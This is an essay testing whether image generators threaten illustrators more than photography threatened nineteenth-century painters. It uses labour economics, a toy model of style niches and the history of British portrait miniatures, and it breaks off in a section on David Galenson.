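# Are image generators that imitate any style a different kind of threat to artists than the camera was?

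## The argument and the ideas needed to test it

A text-to-image model is a program trained on captioned pictures to make new pictures from written descriptions. Several, including Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2, reached the public in 2022. They let anyone produce in minutes, for a few dollars or for nothing, the sort of polished image that publishers, game studios and advertisers had been paying illustrators to make.

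Artists who objected to image generators soon heard that nineteenth-century painters had feared photography would ruin them, and that painting survived. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022), which appeared in the first months of the new programs, concludes that AI is "fundamentally no different than photography or digital art" in its threat to the art market. *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) draws a more hopeful comparison, calling text-to-image generation "the new photography" because it opens picture-making to people who lack rare talent.

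The usual reply to the comparison with the camera is that the camera took over one kind of picture and left painters other work, while a generative model can imitate every style and leaves artists none to move to. Style here means the recurring look of an artist, studio or genre (its line, colour, composition and subjects), as distinct from any one work.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the reply runs like this:

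1. The camera automated one kind of picture, the accurate likeness of whatever stood in front of the lens.
2. Painters who lost that work moved to pictures a camera could not take.
3. Developers train a text-to-image model on pictures of every kind, so it covers all styles.
4. Any new style becomes training data once an artist publishes it, so the model soon covers that style too.
5. A displaced artist therefore has no exit option, meaning work that the machine does not do and to which the artist can move.

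Steps 1 and 2 treat the camera as a single-purpose technology, a machine that takes over one kind of task and leaves neighbouring tasks to people. The decline of the painted portrait miniature seems to fit that description. But step 2 is a claim about art history that people often repeat without checking.

The argument also has a gap before step 5. A program that can produce a style takes income from an artist only if buyers treat its pictures as a substitute, a product they take in place of another, and the money they spend goes to someone other than the artist. People who make the argument tend to assume both conditions hold.

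In a July 2026 essay for Art Basel, the art writer Anny Shaw gave the popular version of the history, in which photography took over some of painting's functions, painters answered with Impressionism, Expressionism and eventually abstraction, and AI now presents "a much more fundamental challenge". But she thinks AI is unlikely to replace artists entirely, because the art market has long paid for scarcity, authorship and reputation. She expects a polarised trade in which a handful of famous artists and a few technology companies take most of the value. So a person can accept the whole contrast with the camera without accepting step 5, at least for artists whose names sell.

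Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same argument about work in general in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He starts with farming. Machines first did parts of the job, and a farmer whose machines did 90 percent of it could do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. When tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything, farm workers moved to factories. Amodei worries that AI matches much more of what people can do than earlier machines, which matched only a small part. Someone who lost a job in finance could once have tried consulting or law, but a system that disrupts all three removes those options at the same time. Artists make this argument about oil painting, comics and book covers.

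Amodei has since put more weight on the other side. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he had invoked the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that making something cheaper to produce can raise the total amount people use, while warning that AI moves faster than earlier technologies did. In July Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in US unemployment from AI. That finding bears on Amodei's forecast but hardly on illustrators, who are so small a part of the labour force that their whole trade could disappear without changing the national figure.

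### What artists wrote in 2022

In October 2022, Steven Zapata, an artist who teaches drawing online, published one of the fullest statements of the argument, a video essay called *The End of Art* (Zapata, 2022). In it, he answers a series of common defences of image models. He focuses on what the companies took from artists and what will happen to those artists, and says he has "no problem" calling machine pictures art.

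Zapata never mentions the camera. He comes closest under the heading "AI is just a new tool", where he imagines a worker on a car assembly line. The worker would be wrong to call each new wrench, drill or rivet gun a replacement, but right to call a robotic arm one. Zapata says he has welcomed new tools all his life, from Microsoft Paint before the age of ten to virtual-reality sculpting, and can tell a tool from a replacement. His evidence is mostly marketing copy. The announcement of Stable Diffusion promised that billions of people would make stunning art within seconds, and it never used the word "artist". This is better evidence of what the company wanted to sell than of what buyers would do. Zapata partly concedes this when he writes that advertising alone could change how the public sees artists, whether or not the product lives up to it.

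Zapata also considers a version of the exit option that colleagues were suggesting to one another, which was to leave single images to the machine and move to telling stories through games, animation and comics. He answers with a forecast, made in October 2022, that language models will write the stories, image models will draw them, and the volume of automatic work will bury anything a person makes.

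Molly Crabapple, an illustrator and author, made a shorter and harsher case that December in her Los Angeles Times article *Beware a world where artists are replaced by robots. It's starting now* (2022). She wrote that the programs can imitate anyone whose pictures they were trained on, so clients never need to hire that person again. She conceded that the programs had flaws, such as drawing extra fingers, but pointed out that publishers were already using the results for book covers and editorial illustration, the ordinary jobs many illustrators live on. She predicted that a tiny elite would survive as a status symbol for its buyers and that everyone else would be replaced, with only low-paid work left cleaning up the machine's mistakes.

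Crabapple does not compare the models with the camera either, but with the self-acting spinning mule, which British factory owners commissioned in 1825 to break the power of striking textile workers. The mule did only one job, so it is an odd precedent for someone who thinks the new machines are unlike the old ones, but she is interested in the motive of the people who paid for it. The five-step argument is therefore a reconstruction. Its second half comes from Zapata and Crabapple, while the comparison with the camera comes mainly from people who want to reassure artists.

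One of those people was Greg Ruth, an illustrator who has worked in comics since 1993. He wrote on Muddy Colors, a website for illustrators, that he remembered Photoshop "ringing the death bell" for his field and had read Victorian articles that proclaimed the death of painting. He advised any artist who felt threatened by Midjourney to change and outgrow whatever made the work easy to imitate: "I promise you, the AI cannot follow you in this." That flatly denies step 4. But he thought storyboard artists and others whose work is largely technical might lose it within a few years, and he shared a friend's fear that the cheap assignments on which beginners learn would vanish. He also admitted that his own career, in film posters and record packaging, was in a sheltered part of the field.

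### Coverage, pursuit and operation

The disagreement between Ruth and Zapata contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

Coverage is the claim that image generators can imitate every style. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025) tested this claim directly. The researchers gave twelve image models the same 73 prompts, spanning painting styles of the past five centuries, and surveyed people on the results. The models did impressive work but had significant difficulty reproducing historical styles faithfully. They included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the result applies to a particular moment in the technology's development. Amodei's example of the wrong number of fingers is a reason not to rely heavily on this result, because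 many users thought that fault was inherent in the technology, but developers fixed it.

Buyers apply a looser standard than fidelity to a Renaissance master. They treat a style as covered once the generated pictures are good enough for their purposes. Crabapple's observation about book covers suggests that some clients found generated images good enough while generators were still drawing hands with six fingers.

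Pursuit is the claim that image generators imitate new styles soon after they appear. Zapata describes an artist who brings the machine a novel idea, and the machine distils the "creative seed" and redistributes it endlessly. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, can already teach a program one person's look. In 2022 users were imitating the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski without fine-tuning, by putting his name in their prompts. Zapata thought a model built only on public-domain and voluntarily supplied pictures would leave "much art" for people to make. *Opt-In Art* (2024) gives reason to doubt this. It describes a model trained without art and then shown a few examples of an artist's style. The model imitated the style about as well as models trained on large art collections, according to crowd-sourced judgments and measures of similarity. Leaving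 artists out of the original training data would not protect a new style from anyone who had a few pictures of it.

Whether an artist can make a living from a new style depends on how long imitators take to copy it. Suppose an artist spends six months developing a style and then, until copies appear, earns enough extra each month to repay one month of that work. If copies take two years to appear, the extra income repays the work four times over. If they appear after one month, five months of work are lost. Ruth and Zapata could both be right, about different artists, if some styles take much longer to copy than others.

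The claim about operation is that customers run the image generator themselves. A person who wanted a photographic portrait in the 1850s went to a photographer, so the camera took work from one kind of picture-maker and gave some of it to another. If art directors and authors type their own prompts, no second trade gains that work. Zapata did not expect artists to be able to make a living writing prompts, because every prompt and every choice among the results trains the system to work without the person choosing. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?*, however, describes artists who use generative models as part of their own process, which would put them in roughly the same position as the photographers.

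Each of the three conditions can hold without the others. If generators could imitate every existing style but artists operated them, the change would be a good deal like the arrival of photography. If they could do so but were slow to imitate new styles, inventive artists could still make a living, while those who work competently in a familiar style would earn very little. The argument's conclusion follows only if all three conditions hold.

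### Displacement, new tasks and breadth

Economists' terms for this come largely from the work of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who analyse a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which machines can take over. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) describes two opposing forces. Displacement is the loss of paid tasks to a machine. The creation of new tasks adds paid work that did not exist before and in which people have the advantage over machines. In their account, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, while automation does not always do so. Using industry data, they attributed the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

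An exit option is a kind of work that people already buy, such as landscapes for a portrait painter. A new task is work that didn't exist before, such as retouching photographs after the camera arrived. The artists' argument rules out both, because it holds that generators can already imitate existing kinds of work (coverage) and can learn to imitate any new kind that artists invent (pursuit).

In this framework, there may not be enough new tasks, or they may not suit the people who lost the old ones. So economists can test part of the camera contrast by comparing what happened to occupations when a technology reached most of their tasks with what happened when it reached only a few. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, did this with almost two centuries of American data. They had a language model write descriptions of the tasks in each census occupation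 for every decade from 1850 to 2010, then measured how closely the text of patents from the same period matched those descriptions. For each occupation, they calculated the average exposure of its tasks to new technology and how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks.

Occupations with higher average exposure to new technology later had lower employment growth. At a given average, employment did better where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could shift their effort to tasks the technology did not affect. Automatic telephone switching replaced nearly everything an operator did, and the operators' jobs disappeared. Software that files an economist's expense reports gives the economist more time for research. The pattern held in every period examined except 1880 to 1920, when changes in the census definitions of occupations made the record unclear.

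Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found the same two effects for AI inside firms. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's average exposure cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years. A similar rise in concentration increased that share by about 7.5 percent. Their measure of AI use ends in 2023, so it mostly misses generative AI. It also covers people on company payrolls, whereas many illustrators are freelancers.

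These studies support the general form of the artists' argument, that broad technologies harm workers and that having other work to move to reduces the harm. They do not settle whether image models are broad in the relevant sense. Drawing in a certain style is only one of an illustrator's tasks, which also include reading a manuscript, proposing ideas, arguing with an art director, revising and delivering on time. A machine could master every style yet remain narrow if clients still needed a person for the rest. Ruth relies on this point when he says a program cannot respond to an editor as an illustrator can. Zapata answers that the companies want to leave no tasks for the artist, and four years of better models have made that ambition look less far-fetched.

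### Cheap pictures and total spending

A machine that does most of the work can still increase the total amount of paid work if lower prices bring in enough new buyers. The price elasticity of demand measures this response as the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, shows why employment grows when the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose output per worker rises by one percent and competition passes the whole gain on to buyers as a lower price. The price then falls by one percent, and the quantity sold rises by e percent, where e is the elasticity. Each unit also takes one percent less labour, so employment changes by about e − 1 percent.

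During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew. Employment later fell. The broadwoven textile industry had a little over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, with foreign trade accounting for part of the drop. Bessen argues that people with few clothes buy a lot more cloth when it gets cheaper, but people with full wardrobes and curtains at every window do not.

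Lower prices might or might not lead people to buy many more pictures. A magazine needs one cover per issue whatever the price. But many people who would enjoy a custom illustration, for a self-published novel or a family joke, never commissioned one because it cost too much.

A small example connects this to the question of exits. It has ten niches, such as portraits, fantasy covers and children's books, with 100 artists in each. Every artist makes one picture a month and sells it at a price of 1. Buyers in each niche want 100 × p^(−e) pictures a month, where p is the price, so at a price of 1 they buy all 100.

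Now a machine takes over one niche, and its 100 artists spread evenly over the other nine, so each of those has about 111 artists. Buyers will take 111 pictures only if the price falls to 0.9^(1/e), which is 0.90 when e is 1 and 0.95 when e is 2. The displaced artists can therefore keep working at a modestly lower price. The artists already in the nine niches face the same drop in price, although the machine did not enter their niches.

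If the machine takes all ten niches and the price falls to 0.10, total spending on pictures changes by a factor of 0.1^(1−e).

| Elasticity (e) | Price in the open niches after a machine takes one of ten | Price in the open niches after it takes five of ten | Total spending after it takes all ten, against spending before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1,000% |

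Switching styles protects artists less and less as image generators take over more niches. With an elasticity of 1 and nine of the ten niches taken over, all 1,000 artists crowd into the last one and earn 0.10 each, the same as the machine's price. The argument therefore doesn't require generators to handle every style, and finding one they still handle badly does little to refute it.

Artists receive the money in the last column only if they, and not the customers, run the machine. When e is 1 and artists run it, buyers take 10,000 pictures at 0.10, each artist sells ten, and everyone earns what they earned before, less the cost of the software. If customers run it, artists earn nothing, however large the market grows. If artists keep only part of the business, the share they need to match their old income depends on e. When e is 2, they need a tenth of total spending at the new price, but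 when e is 0.5, even all of it would leave them with about a third of their old income.

Bessen's model excludes cases in which a machine replaces people completely, which he considers rare. His reassuring history of cotton is about workers who still tended the looms. For pictures, the dispute is over whether machines will replace people completely.

The example leaves out a lot. It assumes that artists can change niche without retraining, though a children's illustrator may need years to become a convincing concept artist. It also assumes that buyers do not care who made the picture, which biases the example in the machine's favour.

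### Measuring the effect

A fall in illustrators' work after 2022 does little by itself to prove that image generators were the cause, because interest rates and advertising budgets also changed and the pandemic ended. The standard way to account for such changes is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one.

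Suppose illustration jobs on a freelance site fall from 1,000 a month to 700 after an image model appears, while jobs in a trade the model cannot do fall from 500 to 450. Illustration lost 300 jobs and the other trade lost 50, so the estimated effect of the model is a loss of 250 jobs. The estimate falls to 200 if we compare percentages instead, because the other trade shrank by 10 percent and the same decline would have left illustration with 900 jobs.

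Both answers assume parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed alike without the model. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that trends that are parallel in counts are generally not parallel in percentages, and argues, partly for this reason, that the method should not automatically count as a quasi-experiment. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the statistical literature, recommends plotting the two groups over time to see whether they moved together before the event, asking whether that check could have detected a worrying gap, and reporting how far the trends would have to diverge to overturn the result.

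The ten niches show a difficulty specific to pictures. When a machine takes one niche and drives its price from 1 to 0.10, displaced artists move into the neighbouring niches and prices there fall to 0.90. A researcher who uses those neighbours as the unaffected group will report a drop of 0.80 instead of the true 0.90. The more easily displaced artists can move, the more this comparison understates the drop. If the machine covers every niche, no kind of picture is left to serve as the unaffected group, and the comparison has to come from another trade.

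## The camera and the painters of portrait miniatures

Portrait miniatures were likenesses small enough to hold in one hand, usually painted in watercolour on ivory. Lovers exchanged them, and soldiers gave them away when they enlisted. Miniatures cost less than full-scale portraits, as Meer's *British portrait miniatures* explains, and people often wore them as jewellery, sometimes with a lock of hair. Lester, in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*, a short history on the website of the Royal Society of Miniature Painters, adds that some royal marriage negotiations went ahead only after someone had studied a miniature of the bride.

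By the nineteenth century merchants and professional families bought miniatures too. Orams and Simkin, in *Portraiture in Sussex*, reproduce a pair from 1842 of Rosetta Prendergast and William Fuller, a young couple from Worthing who had just become engaged. Prendergast died the following May, at nineteen, and Fuller later managed a bank branch.

Miniature painters, like other British artists, looked for commissions at the Royal Academy's annual exhibition in London. About 144 of the 384 portraits shown there in 1812 were miniatures, according to the Royal Academy Chronicle's *Gender and the “Present State of … Public Taste”*.

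### What the daguerreotype offered

On 7 January 1839, the French Academy of Sciences announced the daguerreotype, a photograph on a silvered plate made sensitive to light with iodine and treated with mercury vapour. Mulliner (2026), in *The 19th Century*, a chapter of an online history of miniature painting, says a daguerreotype portrait took a few minutes and cost a few shillings, while a miniature took several sittings and cost several pounds. At twenty shillings to the pound, the photograph cost something like a twentieth as much. Mulliner gives no source for these prices and places a painter who died in 1860 in the "late Victorian period", so the ratio is only a rough guide.

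There is better evidence that photography saved sitters time. Spartacus Educational's *The History of Photography in Brighton* quotes the Brighton press in 1841 welcoming a new photographic studio that offered a likeness "without the tedium of sitting for hours to an artist".

But a sitter who chose a photograph gave up colour. Menick, in an essay comparing photography with generative AI, asks whether a grey image on metal and a painted one on ivory were ever interchangeable, and argues that buyers' taste would have had to change radically for one to replace the other. That may overstate the change needed, since someone who wanted to carry a fiancée's portrait might well have accepted grey at a twentieth of the price. The two products also grew more alike. Studios paid painters to colour photographs, and even the best miniaturists with wealthy clients, such as John Henry Brown, tended to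 make their miniatures look like photographs, according to a collector's account, *Miniatures and the Photograph*.

The same collector notes that Henry Pollock, a daguerreotypist in Baltimore, said he made 5,500 likenesses a year, while few miniature painters can have finished more than 100. Twenty years after the daguerreotype appeared, Camille Silvy's fashionable London studio worked even faster. It recorded 806 customers in May 1861 alone, according to Spartacus Educational's *Cartomania*, which covers the craze for small portrait photographs mounted on card.

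Aaron Scharf's *Art and Photography* cites an 1862 estimate, repeated by Menick, of 105 million photographs made in Great Britain. It is not clear whether this was one year's output or everything since 1839. If it covers all 23 years, photographers averaged about 4.6 million pictures a year. That is about 46 times what miniaturists would have produced if, on a generous assumption, a thousand of them had each painted 100 portraits a year. Many of the photographs were views, or extra prints from one sitting, but the number of pictures still seems to have risen by more than the price fell. In the terms Bessen uses for cotton cloth, demand for likenesses probably had an elasticity above 1, so people spent more on them in total. Gernsheim (1962), in *Creative Photography*, describes a growing middle-class demand for inexpensive portraits decades before anyone had a working camera.

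### How fast the trade shrank

The usual evidence for the collapse of the miniature is that the Royal Academy exhibited more than 300 in 1830 and 33 in 1870. *The English Miniature* (Quennell, 1982), a review of a book of the same name, also gives a count for the Academy's 1838 exhibition.

| Exhibition | Miniatures shown | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1812 | about 144 | Royal Academy Chronicle |
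| 1830 | more than 300 | commonly quoted figure |
| 1838 | over 200, by some thirty artists | Quennell |
| 1870 | 33 | commonly quoted figure |

The other two counts make the figure for 1830 believable. They also show that the number of miniatures had fallen by about a third by 1838, before anyone in London could buy a photograph, which makes 1830 a problematic starting point. That early drop may be real, or it may come from the counting, because the Academy often renamed the category for miniatures and in some years did not separate them at all. The counts also measure what the Academy hung, which is not quite the same as what families bought.

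Accounts of when portrait miniatures declined differ by nearly twenty years. Mulliner says the commercial market collapsed within a decade of 1839. Lester says miniatures were rare at the Academy by the late 1850s, and Quennell says they began to lose their popular appeal only in the 1860s.

Census figures support the later dates. The official report on the 1861 census of England and Wales, reproduced in Vision of Britain's *Occupations of the People*, counts 45 photographers in 1851 and 2,534 in 1861. The 1851 figure is probably too low, because census clerks generally classed people under the first trade they listed. William Constable, who owned the Brighton studio of 1841, listed flour manufacturing before photography in 1851. Still, there can't have been enough photographers in 1851 to put most miniaturists out of work.

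Orams and Simkin's list of miniature painters with Sussex connections fits this timing. Going by the first date they give for each painter's work, 13 began between 1820 and 1839, 9 between 1840 and 1859 and only 4 between 1860 and 1879. The sample is small and covers only one county, but it suggests that fewer and fewer people entered the trade over forty years. A gradual decline like this is easier on people than a sudden one. A miniaturist who was forty when the daguerreotype appeared was about sixty by the time miniatures became rare.

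### Where the painters went

Some miniature painters became photographers. Menick reports that Scharf names several who had switched by 1841, two years after the daguerreotype was introduced. Henry Collen, whom Queen Victoria had appointed her miniature painter, became the first professional in London to work with the calotype, an early photographic process on paper. Edwin Dalton Smith, who had moved from drawing plants for botanical books to painting portraits, opened a photographic studio in Old Bond Street in 1857 to add to his income from painting. Charles Basebe, who painted Prince Albert and many cricketers, went on making miniatures into the 1860s, but four of his sons worked as photographers.

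Others coloured photographs by hand. Lester says many miniaturists had no other way to make a living, and finds it ironic that they were tinting the pictures that had replaced theirs. In 1853, for example, the London colourist Alfred Reindel paid for 21-year-old Anton Schell to come from Frankfurt, on a contract to "retouch and perfect" portraits. The arrangement ended in a court case over breach of contract. Schell then opened his own photographic studio in Pimlico and later moved to Brighton. He called himself a portrait painter in later censuses and showed a miniature at the Royal Academy in 1894. Photography had provided his first job in England and several years of work after that.

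Richard Buckner painted miniatures in his family's house near Chichester, studied in Rome, and turned to large portraits in the 1840s. By the early 1860s he was reportedly earning more than £6,000 a year. Nothing in his story ties the change to the camera, but it shows that it was possible for a miniature painter to find other work.

Alfred Tidey had less luck outside portraiture. In about 1845 he showed a miniature scene, *Boy with White Mice*, to the poet and banker Samuel Rogers, who called it "better than Murillo" and urged him to carry on in the same style. Tidey lacked the courage to tell him that nobody had offered to buy it. Tidey recalled that photography was then threatening to "annihilate" miniature painting. A boy with mice was hardly a subject for the cameras of 1845, so he had found a kind of picture that photography did not compete with, but he still needed people to buy it.

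Daniel Byrne carried on as a miniature painter. The Brighton census of 1861 listed him as one, and directories still did twenty years later.

These careers are a skewed sample, because they belong to people who left traces in exhibition catalogues and trade directories, and a miniaturist who became a clerk would not have. Women may have found it harder to move into photography than men did. In 1812 miniatures made up about two-thirds of the portraits women showed at the Academy, against 38 percent of all portraits there, so women had more to lose. The 1861 table in Ditto Books' *Alphabetical and classified arrangement of the occupations of the males and females* lists 168 women among 2,534 photographic artists and assistants, or 7 percent. Women were 16 percent of painters and a third of the 344 people who coloured prints and maps.

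Omissions in the census probably explain some of that gap. The 1891 census recorded no occupation for Keturah Collings, whose husband ran a portrait studio in Hove. Orams and Simkin presume she worked there, and she later opened her own studio in London.

### Hans Rooseboom's objection

The photography scholar and curator Hans Rooseboom thinks historians have too easily accepted the story that the camera harmed painters. Menick, who calls him perhaps the field's lone skeptic, summarises his essay "Myths and misconceptions: photography and painting in the nineteenth century". Rooseboom points out that there are "barely any hard figures at all" on how many portrait painters there were or what they earned. He also finds that miniature painting in the Netherlands was declining before photography existed, so the camera cannot be the only cause. The Dutch artists he studied hardly suffered, and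 some may have benefited.

He is right about earnings, and this matters for anyone who wants to use this history to frighten or reassure illustrators. The evidence for the Sussex painters is Buckner's reported £6,000 a year, Smith's decision to take on a second line of business, and the estate of less than £300 that Basebe left in 1880, which isn't enough to work out a typical income. Mulliner may be right that many skilled miniaturists were ruined, but gives no numbers or names. The more cheerful claim that painters moved smoothly to other work is no better supported.

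Whether miniature painting was already declining before photography is harder to judge. In Britain, the number of miniatures at the Academy fell from more than 300 to a little over 200 before the daguerreotype, which is consistent with an early decline. In France, *Mme. Debillemont-Chardon's Miniatures*, a 1910 article in the art magazine The Studio, dates the fall from the reign of Louis Philippe, which began in 1830, but also calls photography's responsibility "in principle indisputable". Another Studio article, *The Beauchamp Miniatures at the Victoria and Albert Museum* (1917), puts part of the blame on miniaturists who began making small copies of other artists' pictures.

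But a trade can already be shrinking when a machine arrives and still lose most of its remaining customers to it. If miniatures had gone on disappearing from the Academy at the 1830 to 1838 rate, about twelve a year, there would have been none left by the mid-1850s even without photography. That isn't believable, which shows that two counts are weak evidence of a trend. A proper test would follow miniatures and large portraits through the same catalogues year by year. Even then, painters like Buckner moved from one group to the other, so the comparison would be distorted by the kind of spillover that the ten niches illustrate.

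Rooseboom's other work also suggests that the camera took over more slowly than people assume. The Dutch article *Grafiek naar vroege foto's, 1839-1870* notes that artists and printers still made large numbers of portraits and views as prints after 1839, partly because nobody could print a photograph on a press.

The standard story is partly right. Miniatures became scarce in Britain after photography spread, and photography is still the most likely main cause, because it supplied the same keepsake for a fraction of the price and painters at the time named it as the threat. The decline probably took twenty or thirty years rather than ten, and the trade may already have been shrinking before photography arrived. How the painters' incomes changed is unknown.

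### One product, and the jobs around the camera

The case bears on the argument about image generators mainly through what the camera could make and how it was operated. The early camera could make only one thing that miniaturists sold, a small likeness, and could not make it in colour. It took long enough to affect large portraits that Buckner could build a career on them.

The photographer operated the camera and the sitter paid, so the extra money people spent on likenesses went to a trade that painters could join. By 1861 there were 2,534 photographers, which seems to be far more than the number of miniaturists they displaced. Only some thirty miniaturists exhibited at the Academy in 1838, and although many more must have worked without exhibiting, a great many of them could have found work as photographers. In the ten years when England and Wales gained about 2,500 photographers, the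 number of engravers, whose work the census report thought photography had "interfered with", fell by only 233.

These were new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, and hand-colouring suited a miniaturist's skills almost exactly. But the new tasks were also open to people who weren't painters. Constable had already succeeded in science, art and business when he opened his studio at 58. Many other newcomers must have come from outside the art trades, since there were too few miniaturists to fill the posts.

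Photographers did pursue the advantages that miniature painters still had, but the evidence of this is faint. Mathieu Deroche, a French photographer, developed portraits on enamelled copper, coloured them by hand and fired them in a kiln to make the colour permanent. A Paris firm sold a box of chemicals and paints for floating the film of a photograph onto curved glass and colouring it from behind. But these methods came late in the century, and both still needed somebody to do the colouring. Painters kept their advantage in colour for decades, which is longer than an illustrator has when a new style can be copied from a few pictures.

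### The revival of the 1890s

In 1888, George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a camera that customers could operate themselves. They sent the camera back to the company, which developed the pictures and returned it with fresh film. Professional photographers then faced the problem that artists complain of today, that customers could use a machine to make pictures themselves.

Arthur Esme Collings, Keturah's husband, was one of them. He ran the studio in Hove and made more than thirty short films in 1896. By 1897 he seems to have given up films to concentrate on painted miniatures, which he promoted with a booklet called *The Revival of Miniature Art*. In 1899 he was the only miniature painter in the Sussex trade directory. Don Shelton, whom Orams and Simkin quote as an expert on miniatures, believes Collings painted at least one of his miniatures over a photograph.

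Collings joined an existing movement. An exhibition at the South Kensington Museum in 1863 had failed to bring the miniature back, but in May 1896 a group of painters founded the Society of Miniature Painters, which held its first show that year at 175 New Bond Street. By 1899 Collings had a studio at the same address. Edward VII gave the society a royal charter in 1904, and it still exists as the Royal Society of Miniature Painters, Sculptors and Gravers. Menick, again following Scharf, says the Royal Academy began hanging miniatures by the hundred in the 1890s and continued for two decades.

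According to Scharf, miniatures revived because they were now the novelty and photographs had become ordinary. The collector adds that photographs had turned out to fade and that the Arts and Crafts movement had made handwork fashionable. H. M. Tindall, a magazine writer, argued in 1899 that people no longer accepted a coloured photograph as "a substitute for a genuine miniature". He was writing about Collings and agreeing with him, so this is partly a sales pitch, but it does describe a change in what buyers wanted. Fifty years earlier they had treated the two as the same kind of thing, whereas now some would pay for handwork as well as a likeness.

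The new buyers still wanted something close to a photograph. The royal photographers W. & D. Downey, who may have started the fashion, copied their own photographic portraits in watercolour on ivory. In 1918 a writer in The Studio still complained, in *Modern Miniatures*, about "the persistence of the photographic convention".

The revival did little for the people whom the camera had displaced. In Orams and Simkin's list, 37 painters began work between 1880 and 1914, and 31 of them were women, compared with 9 of the 22 who began between 1820 and 1859. Several of the 37 are on record for only a year or two. Collings was the only one listed in the 1899 directory, so few of the others can have been running a business as miniaturists in the county. Smith, Basebe and Buckner were all dead by 1884. Byrne, who had painted miniatures for more than forty years, died in early 1896, shortly before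 the society was founded.

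## Whether the camera pushed painters into new styles

Most of the miniaturists who stayed in business after 1839 worked as photographers or colourists. The hopeful comparison with AI relies on a broader claim, that photography freed painters from copying what they saw and so led them to Impressionism and eventually to abstraction. If that is right, painters invented kinds of pictures that nobody had been buying, rather than just falling back on the work the camera had left them, and illustrators facing image generators could hope to do the same.

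### Hertzmann's history

Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe Research, argues in *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) that before photography only artists could make realistic pictures, so nobody had to separate the skill of copying from the rest of art. Painters kept getting better at copying, up to the "dazzling realism" of John Everett Millais and the other Pre-Raphaelites in England. Then cameras became cheaper and easier to use, realistic photographs were commonplace by the end of the nineteenth century, and painters had to ask what was left for them to do.

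Hertzmann's evidence is mostly what painters said. James McNeill Whistler, who painted hazy night scenes of the Thames in the 1870s, wrote that if copying a surface made someone an artist, "the king of artists would be the photographer". Edvard Munch said he had no fear of photography as long as nobody could use it "in heaven and in hell". Vincent van Gogh told his brother around 1888 that even a mirror image captured in full colour would be no more a picture than a photograph was. Hertzmann concludes that photography was probably one of the major catalysts of modern art, a more cautious claim than the popular version.

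These remarks show that painters had the camera in mind, but not that it changed what they painted. If anything, Van Gogh's remark is evidence against that. He was rejecting a perfect colour photograph, which nobody could yet buy, so he can't simply have been turning to what the camera couldn't yet do. He thought exact copying was the wrong aim, whether by a painter or a camera.

Millais is an awkward example too. He painted *Ophelia*, which Hertzmann uses to illustrate how realistic painting had become, in 1851, twelve years after the daguerreotype. Some painters were evidently becoming more exact while photography spread. In February 1839, *Self-Operating Processes of Fine Art*, an article in The Spectator in London, told humbler artists not to despair for their jobs. It predicted that photographs would make the public fussier about accuracy, so painters would have to draw more correctly.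 The writer, who had not yet seen a daguerreotype, also expected painters to have more use for "taste and invention", and was right about that part of what followed.

### What Delaroche and Baudelaire said

Popular histories often open with the French history painter Paul Delaroche, who supposedly saw a daguerreotype in 1839 and exclaimed, "From today, painting is dead!" Hertzmann begins his account of photography with the line. In a later essay he words it as "This is the end of art", dates it to 1838 and attributes it to J. M. W. Turner as well as Delaroche.

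The remark attributed to Delaroche is poorly sourced. Zsuzsa Farkas's *Mostantól a festészet halott*, a 2015 Hungarian article about the phrase, traces it to a book on photography that Gaston Tissandier published in 1874, thirty-five years after Delaroche supposedly said it and eighteen years after he died. Stephen Bann, the leading modern scholar of Delaroche, found no earlier source. The historian Helmut Gernsheim revived the line in 1955. Farkas allows that Delaroche may have said it anyway, since the lack of an earlier source doesn't prove he didn't.

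Delaroche's known opinion in 1839 was the opposite. The physicist François Arago, who was trying to get a state pension for Daguerre through the French parliament, asked Delaroche for a letter and quoted it in his report of 3 July, which Daguerre's *History and Practice of Photogenic Drawing* reprints. Delaroche argued against people who thought photography would harm artists, especially engravers. He expected it to give painters a quick way to collect studies, and called it "an immense service already rendered to art". In *Eighteen Thirty-Nine* (1990), Beaumont Newhall, one of the first historians of photography, compared this letter with the famous exclamation and observed that practically every history he had read repeated the exclamation. Arago had reason to seek a favorable opinion because he wanted his bill to pass, but Farkas cites a newspaper of 11 January 1839, five months before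 the bill, that reported much the same praise from Delaroche.

The fear of the camera was real, whoever voiced it. The Getty Museum describes a caricature by Théodore Maurisset in which artists kill themselves because the daguerreotype would make their work obsolete.

The poet Charles Baudelaire's warning is much better sourced, since he published it in his review of the Salon of 1859, the official Paris exhibition. He wrote that if photography took over some of art's functions, it would soon "supplant or corrupt it altogether", helped by the stupidity of the crowd. Like Zapata in 2022, he worried about what the public would come to accept. He didn't predict that painters would turn to new styles. He did call for new techniques in 1863, but his reason was that painters had to work faster to capture the pace of modern life.

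### An explanation without the camera

David Galenson, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks art historians have missed why painting changed because they pay too little attention to markets. The only photographer in *Making Art Modern* (2024) is Nadar, whose vacated studio housed the first Impressionist exhibition.

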